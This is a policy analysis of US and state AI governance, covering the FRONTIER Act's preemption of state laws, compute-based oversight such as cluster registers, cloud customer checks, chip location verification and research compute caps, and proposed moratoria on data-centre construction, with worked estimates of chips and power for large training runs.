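Congress can override state laws, which is known as preemption. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so little of them would remain in force.

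States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and to sue developers that broke the new disclosure and audit rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day.

The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the clause overrode SB 53 at once, some American developers might have no legal duty to publish a framework during that year. A court could avoid this by reading the ban on "new" duties as covering only later state laws, although the sponsors evidently intended it to cover existing ones too. Congress could prevent the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

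The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would for three years preempt state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that the FRONTIER Act grew out of the same effort, but that its preemption clause covers fewer subjects and has no end date. A three-year limit would force Congress to check whether the federal rules were working before extending the ban on state rules. Nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act by early December, and Newsweek reports that it could conflict with some of California's plans for testing and controlling AI development. The Senate negotiators also want to override state AI laws.

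Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. AB 1 would change the reporting rules to cover them, but the FRONTIER Act would probably override that change, along with California's proposal to place evaluators inside companies. California's emergency orders might survive, because the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause does not mention a power to stop a model, and the Act's rule against other ways of blocking a model applies only to federal officials. California could then suspend a model that the Commerce Secretary had chosen to leave alone, but it would have lost the state incident reports and evaluators that might have helped it decide when to act.

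## Regulating the use of large-scale computing power

A release review covers only the models that developers submit. To find the others, a government needs another source of information, and Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the best one. They give four reasons: large clusters are detectable, governments can keep people from using chips, officials can measure computing power, and few companies supply it. Each of these is less true now than when they wrote in February 2024.

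### What a large training run needs

A simple formula gives the number of chips in a training run:

chips = C / (s × t)

C is the training compute in FLOP, s is the effective speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer wants to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, with chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

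10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6) = about 32,000 chips

32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = about 45 megawatts

That is roughly the average electricity use of 37,000 American homes. The figures fit Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022 with a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. The chip itself draws about half of the 1.4 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the server around it, the network and the cooling. The example assumes that the developer gets 40 per cent of the rated speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. It also assumes that no chip breaks down and that the first attempt succeeds.

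Newer chips need less power for the same work. Each Blackwell processor in Nvidia's GB200 systems has a rated speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and uses roughly 2 kilowatts including cooling. In 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, it is twice as fast. At 40 per cent of the rated speed, a 90-day run needs:

| Processor | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Power | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Power |
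|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 12,900 | 26 MW | 1,290 | 2.6 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 13 MW | 640 | 1.3 MW |

A model that counts as a systemic risk in Europe could therefore be trained on about 640 processors using little more than a megawatt of power, which many ordinary data centres can supply.

### The four properties in 2026

A 26-megawatt site is still hard to hide from a grid operator or a satellite. But companies have built many sites of that size since 2024, and most of them serve customers at least part of the time. Officials can find a building by its electricity use, but they can't tell from that whether anyone inside is training a frontier model.

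Chips may still reach a buyer after a government bans sales to them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes smuggling on a scale large enough to undermine American export controls. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Buyers who cannot acquire chips can often rent them instead.

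Computing power is harder to measure now that large companies own several kinds of chip, because the conversion rate between chips depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A GB200 processor equals 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but about five when each chip runs at its fastest setting, which is 4-bit for the GB200 and 8-bit for the H100. A law based on computing power has to fix these rates, or companies will choose the ones that suit them.

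The supply of chips is still concentrated, though less so among designers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a sample of an AI company's computing records that includes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A regulator that relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss the chips Google designs for its own data centres. Counting chips at the factories would work better, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips for all the American designers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

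### Registers and reports

The lightest rule requires owners to register large clusters, so that officials know who could train a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order required this for clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second at one site, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example has less than a third of that capacity, so its owner would not have had to register it, but the developer would have had to report the training run. To cover clusters that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^19 operations a second. Covering clusters that would take longer would require a lower threshold.

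Biden's register ended when his executive order was revoked in January 2025. The European Union has a similar register for energy use, to which owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report. It gives officials a list of buildings but no count of the AI chips inside.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of individual chips. The factory would record each chip, and each later owner would report buying or selling it. Officials could then notice someone collecting thousands of chips without registering a cluster. No such register exists, and chips sold before it started would be hard to add.

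In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs, but the proposal lost its basis when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, the law behind the reports, so a president could ask for them again without new legislation. The EU similarly requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches its compute threshold. Unless officials can check such reports against other information, they learn only what developers choose to disclose.

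### Identifying cloud customers

Cloud companies could provide that check. They already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and a customer identification rule would require them to verify who each customer is.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule a year later, when Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports. The department could still complete the customer verification part, which rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 and left in place.

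The gap was still open in June 2026, when two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to close it. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but don't adequately cover renting them, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This is much weaker than the 2024 proposal, because a company that wanted to keep a large customer could choose not to report.

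Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers has limits. A customer can rent computing power through a shell company with valid documents. A rule that covers only foreign customers also misses undeclared developers in the United States. Developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, have no cloud company to report on them, so they would have to register their own clusters.

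### Finding a training run that nobody declared

Comparing these records can help a regulator find models that may need a release review. Suppose a cloud company reports that a customer rented 12,900 GB200 processors for 90 days, and no developer has declared a large training run. At the speed assumed above, the customer could have used up to about 10^26 FLOP. The regulator can ask what the customer used the chips for. If the customer was training a model, the regulator learns months before release that the model may need a review, and has time to check the security of the weights.

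The regulator can use the same arithmetic to leave most people alone. A customer with 100 of these processors could do at most 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, even at full rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That is well below the European threshold, so the regulator doesn't need to ask about that customer.

A developer who wants to hide a training run can spread it over several sites. If the developer rents 4,300 processors from each of three companies, none of them sees the whole run. This slows training because the chips must exchange updates over long-distance links, but Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Regulators would therefore have to add up the computing power each customer uses across all companies and sites, whereas Biden's order counted clusters one site at a time. The developer can also rent processors in another country that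 collects no records or doesn't share them.

It is also hard to tell training from ordinary use. In the main training run, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals and send little to the outside world. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups, and their traffic rises and falls with the working day. An inspector could probably tell the two apart from network traffic and power use alone. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts at problems, which looks much like answering customers. As developers do more of this kind of training, traffic patterns become less reliable evidence of training.

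Officials could go further and inspect the programs that customers run, but few customers would accept that. Sastry and colleagues list "privacy-preserving workload monitoring" as an option, which would confirm what kind of work a chip is doing without revealing the data. They say some of the technologies they discuss still need fundamental research.

### Security standards for data centres

A security standard would require the operator of a large cluster to protect the models on it from theft and to isolate dangerous tests from the internet. A regulator or licensed auditor would inspect the site, as in a security audit of a developer. Such a standard could have required an isolated network for tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

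The existing rules apply to developers. European law requires them to protect models with systemic risk and the physical infrastructure they run on, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a detailed technical standard for data centres. Without one, a developer that rents its chips depends heavily on the data centre operator's precautions.

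### Checking where chips are

Export controls would be easier to enforce if a chip could prove roughly where it was. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. The server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

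greatest possible distance = 150 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay. A smuggler can leave the chip disconnected, so the regulator needs a rule about chips that stop responding. This timing check gives only a rough location and does not show what the chip is being used for.

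The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement for exports. A version from August 2025, printed by the House Rules Committee (2025), called for each covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location, starting within a year of the law's passage. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a looser version in March 2026. The newer text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits of the buyer's site.

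Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that an owner who knows roughly when an audit will happen can bring in borrowed chips or move incriminating equipment out. The bill would work better if it required inspections at random times or at very short notice. The bill would also do little to reveal undeclared training in the United States, because it covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad.

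In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In December 2025 the company had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. It would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Both sides may be partly right, because a tool for honest customers doesn't have to withstand people trying to fool it.

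By 9 December the House had put the Chip Security Act into its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to vote within days. The Business Times reports that legislators backed the act more strongly after questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

### Licences for chips and data centres

A licensing requirement lets the government refuse applicants before they get the computing power. Officials also learn from the application who wants the chips, how many and where. The Commerce Department already runs such a system for exports of advanced chips.

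Its most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced import limits. Foreign data centre operators that wanted large quantities under a general authorisation would have had to meet American security standards. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

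Since then the government has used narrower controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the government still allowed Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act, also part of the House's defence bill, would bar sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Act could still be dropped from the bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the same annual bill.

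Officials learn little about domestic training from export licences. They would learn more if data centres that train the most capable models needed a licence, as Microsoft proposed in 2023, but the United States has no such requirement. A regulator could link this licence to the release review by requiring the data centre's operator to confirm, before a training run begins, that the developer has declared the run. This would give the check to a company that can turn the chips off. The check would need a short deadline, because the developer would have to pay for thousands of idle chips while it waited.

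### Limiting the computing power used for AI research

A cap limits how much computing power developers may use for a given purpose. It gives careful and careless companies the same allowance. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, although he would rather block models that lack matching safeguards.

Lifland prefers the cap. Officials must judge how dangerous a model is before they can block it for lack of safeguards, and he thinks bitter disputes over such judgements are hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Under a cap, officials don't have to make that judgement, but they must decide which work counts as research on more capable AI.

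Dean and Larsen describe how this might work. The company logs every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the person or program that started it. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into serving customers, safety work and research that makes AI more capable (capabilities research). About every two weeks, it publishes the totals and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research, and an outside auditor checks the records. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of the company's computing power, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The company can therefore keep its data centres busy and earn money from the chips it is no longer allowed to use for research.

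The proposal's weak points are that a company could leave computing power it rents elsewhere out of the log, or label research as something else. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research might have used 21 per cent, two-fifths more than a 15 per cent cap would allow. In a blog post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

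California's SB 27 would put a cap into law. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and hope the bill passes, but they find several serious gaps. A company could do its research with models below 10^25 FLOP, or leave it to a start-up that the cap doesn't cover. Independent checks of the companies' figures would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit the figures before then.

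The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power. Suppose a company owns equal numbers of H100s and GB200 processors and does all its research on the H100s. Research takes 29 per cent of its computing power if the company counts each chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 17 per cent if it counts each chip's fastest arithmetic. The company could therefore cut its reported research share by 12 percentage points without stopping any experiments. Fixed conversion rates between chips would easily close this loophole.

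A cap could also be built into the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others, which would leave them useful for running models but poor for training large ones. They also discuss chips that run very large jobs only after several parties digitally approve them. Replacing the chips already in use with either design would take years, and a fault or a stolen key could affect thousands of lawful users.

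### An international limit with inspections

A cap in one country doesn't bind developers in another. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Anthropic had suggested a coordinated slowdown in June. It accepted that this would require the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

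The most detailed plan for verified limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would cover a training run the size of DeepSeek's R1, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP.

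Verification would start with governments locating chips by combining factory and sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking and allow more kinds of use.

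The limit of 16 chips fits the ban fairly well. At the effective speed in the first example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would pass 10^22 in 18 days, so someone could carry out a run that needed approval at home. Hidden chips are a bigger problem. If a hundred groups of 16 worked together over the internet with no loss of speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. In practice they would lose a good deal of speed, but better methods for distributed training would reduce the loss. This is one reason the agreement would restrict research that could undermine verification, as well as research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

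Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a few people with a whiteboard can improve an algorithm. Scher and colleagues want restrictions on research to be as narrow as possible, and suggest drawing on experience with limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They think the agreement as a whole would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but could become less effective as AI develops. They accept that the political will does not exist, and that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, risking leaks of secrets and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse.

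### Privacy and trade secrets

The records used to detect undeclared training runs can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. From a report of a planned run, a competitor could learn when to expect a new model and how much its rival is spending. A list of large clusters would help spies and saboteurs choose targets. Logs of what customers ask a model may contain medical or legal secrets, and a government that could read them might use them against its critics.

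For most of the rules, officials need only totals, not content. A cloud company could keep its detailed records to itself and report only customers who might have passed a threshold. An auditor could read logs on the company's premises and take away only the conclusions. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would leave out the transcripts of customers who have arranged for the company to keep none of their data. This protects those customers, but a company could hide research by labelling it as confidential customer work, so the auditor needs another way to check those jobs.

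Sastry and colleagues recommend using controls on computing power only against risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and periodically reviewing which chips the controls cover. Reviews matter because a chip that only a frontier developer can afford today may be in a university laboratory in five years. A threshold based on the speed of a single chip would then bring many ordinary researchers under surveillance, while one based on the total computing power needed for a frontier model would exclude most of them. Sastry and colleagues also want legal and procedural safeguards on every control. For instance, a cloud customer should be able to challenge an order that cuts off its computing power, because an order meant to stop a secret training run could shut down a hospital's software by mistake.

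## Limiting the construction of data centres

The controls described so far apply to chips that someone already owns or rents. A government can also restrict the construction of data centres, which limits how many more chips developers can use. Data centres were a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, mainly because of their effects on energy costs and the environment, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Some supporters of construction limits also want to slow AI down, and the best-known federal bill was written mostly by people with that aim.

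### Five aims and the rules that suit them

People want construction limits for at least five reasons, and a complete halt is the best tool for only one of them.

| Aim | Rule that suits it best | Drawback of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI | A cap on the computing power used for AI research | Existing chips keep running |
| Leverage for other laws | A halt, or a credible threat of one | Also hurts people who have no say over those laws |
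| Lower electricity bills | Charging data centres for the costs they cause | Also stops data centres that would pay their own way |
| A cleaner environment | Limits on emissions and water use | Existing sites keep polluting |
| Local consent | Public hearings and a local vote | A national halt overrules towns that want a data centre |

A new data centre can raise other customers' electricity bills. For example, a utility might build power lines and substations for the data centre and recover the cost at $60 million a year. If the data centre pays only 30 per cent of that under the utility's ordinary prices, other customers pay the remaining $42 million, or $42 a year each if there are a million of them. A rule that charges the data centre the full $60 million solves this problem and still lets the developer build. The rule doesn't help if the data centre uses so much power that the price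 of electricity goes up, which can happen when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations.

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) takes this approach in a weak form. The House passed it in September with support from both parties (Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*). It would require state regulators only to consider charging data centres for the electricity they use (News From The States, 2026, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*). The GRID Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, goes further and would require new data centres to get their power from outside the public grid. That would protect households from both kinds of price rise, but many developers would probably burn gas on site, which would pollute the air nearby.

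Environmental rules can also cover existing data centres, whose emissions a halt on new building would leave unchanged. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reports that a bill New York's legislature passed in 2026 would require large data centres to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

Local consent is hard to arrange because a data centre affects places beyond the town that votes on it. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that a new data centre in one town can raise bills for every customer in the utility's region. Developers who meet opposition can also move to a neighbouring area, as one did when it moved a project across the state line after Memphis residents objected. The institute concludes that the federal government should act, although a federal halt would take the decision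 away from the towns.

### What the moratorium bill would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version is H.R. 9442. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings that mostly quote technology executives on lost jobs, human extinction and the case for a pause. The only finding that mentions electricity is about a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much as the city of New Orleans.

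The bill defines an AI data centre as the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The site must also pass one of two tests:

1. Someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
2. Its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and it is designed or equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

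The first test has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't explain what "at scale" means. The second doesn't mention AI at all. It relies on the fact that AI chips are packed unusually tightly and run hot. Two servers with eight H100s each draw about 20 kilowatts, so a rack needs to hold only two of them to reach the limit. Other kinds of computing reach it too:

| Site | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
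| 26-megawatt cluster that trains frontier models | Yes | Passes both tests |
| 1.3-megawatt cluster that trains a model up to the European threshold | Unclear | Depends on what "at scale" means |
| El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer of about 30 megawatts that simulates nuclear weapons | Yes | Passes the second test, whatever its purpose |
| 100-megawatt Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid | Yes | Same |
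| 30-megawatt bank data centre with air-cooled, 8-kilowatt racks | No, unless it runs AI at scale | Racks draw too little power |
| The same bank data centre with one row of liquid-cooled servers | Probably | The bill sets no minimum number of such servers |

The bill has no exemption for research, medicine or government. Requiring AI use in both tests and replacing "at scale" with a number, such as the site's computing capacity, could fix most of this. An advantage of the present wording is that an inspector can check power and cooling without asking what the customers are doing. This matters because an operator that claims to do weather forecasting could switch to training AI models within days.

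### What the bill would stop

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue the "construction or upgrading" of an AI data centre. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones probably counts. Read literally, the ban would also stop owners from making improvements that the bill's supporters should want, such as installing cooling that wastes less water or an isolated network for dangerous tests.

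If a court decided that replacing chips was only maintenance, computing power could keep growing. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needed 45 megawatts with H100s and 26 megawatts with GB200 processors. An owner who replaced H100s with GB200s could get about 1.7 times as much computing power from the same electricity without any new construction.

The bill also sets no fine for building in violation of it. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to owners who broke the rules, but the government would presumably need a court order to stop construction.

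The Energy Secretary would publish a report every three months on each AI data centre, covering topics such as water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of training runs, so they would do little to help find undeclared frontier models. The Secretary could add these items, because the required topics are only a minimum. Each report would also have to certify that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies, which would be false for many existing sites.

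### The laws that would end the halt

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that did all of the following:

- made the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the wealth of AI companies with the public
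- ensured that later data centres would not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- let affected communities approve or reject those data centres, and made the sites create union jobs

The bill combines the two proposals, although it would not itself create an approval requirement. The requirement it calls for is broader than most supporters of release review want. It applies to "artificial intelligence products", with no threshold, so a literal version would require federal review of spam filters and chess programs.

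Some of the other conditions may be impossible to meet. No law can ensure that a large new user of electricity never raises anyone's bill, and economists don't know how to prevent all job losses from a new technology. In practice, Congress would decide when it had done enough, because the halt ends only when one of the new laws expressly ends it. A later Congress could also repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions, so the list sets out what the sponsors want but can't force Congress to deliver it.

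### The export ban

The bill's last section is meant to stop construction from moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on the list.

Hardly any country would qualify. Even China, which already requires approval for most public chatbots, would still need comparable laws on jobs, wealth, electricity and local consent. The ban would therefore cover allies such as Britain and Japan from the first day. The section does not end the ban when the halt in the United States ends. It also leaves "artificial intelligence data center" undefined, because the bill's definition applies only to the section on the halt. If officials borrowed that definition, the ban would keep American equipment out of a large liquid-cooled weather-forecasting computer in Germany.

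### Who supports a halt

Sanders introduced the Senate bill without cosponsors. In the House, the original cosponsors included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee. Progressive Secretary's campaign page, *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*, lists Demand Progress and several other progressive groups as supporters. Josh Hawley, a Republican, has also called for a moratorium.

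In the summer of 2026 most leading Democrats did not back a moratorium on building data centres. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee about to vote on data centres was not considering one. In *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), Kathy Castor, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, said she did not think Congress could "just stop everything now". Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, said in the same article that data centres must pay their fair share but that his party had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

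Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June, after about half a dozen towns in his New Jersey district had halted or rejected data centres. In July he told Siegel that he would first try for federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and would turn to a moratorium if those failed.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. The backlash against data centres was widespread by then, but it was mainly about energy costs and the environment, so the result is weak evidence that voters want to slow AI.

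On 17 November McGovern, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence, called on Congress to pass the moratorium bill. The Times Republican reports that Pingree cited energy prices, the grid, pollution and health. The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon, because President Trump wants more data centres and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

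### New York's pause

States and towns can limit data centre construction without Congress. By July, 14 states had proposed bans, and Maine's had failed by one vote, according to Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*. That month, a county in Maryland adopted a two-year moratorium, and New York became the first state with a moratorium.

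New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July, directing the state's environment department to stop processing discretionary permits, such as certain water and air permits, for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another department finishes a study of the industry's effects on the environment. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026).

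Unlike the federal bill, the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* adds that the exemption covers quantum computing and Empire AI, a research consortium. The order does not affect local permits or state applications that were complete by 14 July. A developer who needs no discretionary state permit can therefore still build.

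Press accounts made the pause sound stricter. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put a large figure on the lost construction, but at least two of the biggest projects kept moving:

- In Massena, near the St Lawrence River, the town board voted 3–2 in September to clear the way for a 635-megawatt data centre, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026).
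- At an industrial park called STAMP, Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500-megawatt site close to the historic homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. The seller of the land said the day after the order that the $142 million sale would go ahead, according to Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*. In December Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* called the project a test of whether the state's restrictions can influence developments already under way.

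A data centre may not open even if a town has approved it or a developer has bought land for it. The town's approval doesn't replace a state permit, and the developer may have bought the land in the hope that the pause will be short.

The legislature had wanted stricter rules. Its Responsible Data Center Development Act would cover sites of 20 megawatts or more, set separate electricity and water rates for them and require public hearings. *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) reports that Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act during negotiations. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that lawmakers rallied for stricter rules on 2 December, while the legislation was on its way to the governor.

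The 50-megawatt threshold may make sense for the grid, but it does little to limit frontier AI. A 49-megawatt site could hold about 24,500 GB200 processors, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days at the speed assumed earlier. New York still has good reason to worry about its grid. Foley & Lardner report that requests to connect data centres had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026, with more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025 alone.

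### How much a halt would slow AI

A construction halt would limit the growth of computing power, and developers have relied on very fast growth to make their models better. Developers would keep the chips they already have, so they could continue training models in existing data centres. They could also move chips from serving customers to research if they wanted to go faster.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate the effect. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete half the time. It assumes that this grows in proportion to computing power:

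future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose computing power has tripled every year while the time horizon has doubled every six months. If slower construction halves the exponential growth rate, computing power grows by a factor of only about 1.7 a year and the time horizon doubles every twelve months. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, or about 20 days, requires 4.3 doublings, which would take 52 months instead of 26.

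The formula works less well for a complete halt. It predicts that if computing power stops growing, progress stops too. This is hard to believe because researchers can still find better algorithms with the chips they have.

The AI Futures Project has a computer model that other forecasters used to study waiting periods. In spring 2026 someone ran it on the assumption that all growth in computing power for training and experiments would stop on a chosen date. The milestone in the table is an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming.

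| Growth stops at the start of | Milestone without the halt | Milestone with the halt | From milestone to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 | 2039 | Well over 5 years, instead of 1.3 |
| 2029 | Early 2030 | March 2031 | About 4 years, instead of 1.3 |

In the model, a halt in 2027 delays the milestone by about nine years, but a halt in 2029 delays it by only one, because developers have already built most of the computing power they need by then. The later date is also more politically realistic, since Trump can veto a halt until January 2029. If AI is now closer to automating research than the model assumed in the spring, even a halt in 2027 would cause a shorter delay than the first row shows.

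Both rows probably overstate what an American law could do, because they assume that growth stops completely. A real halt would leave gaps, such as data centres in other countries and chip replacements that courts allowed as maintenance. Chipmakers could also store the chips they couldn't sell. If the halt ended after two years, developers could install them as fast as they could find power, and would make up part of the lost time.

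State pauses would take longer to affect AI than the federal bill, which would stop work on half-built sites. Data centres take a year or two to build, so when a pause spares projects that already have their paperwork, as New York's does, little changes for AI until those projects are finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that longer waits will slow the growth of computing power even without new laws.

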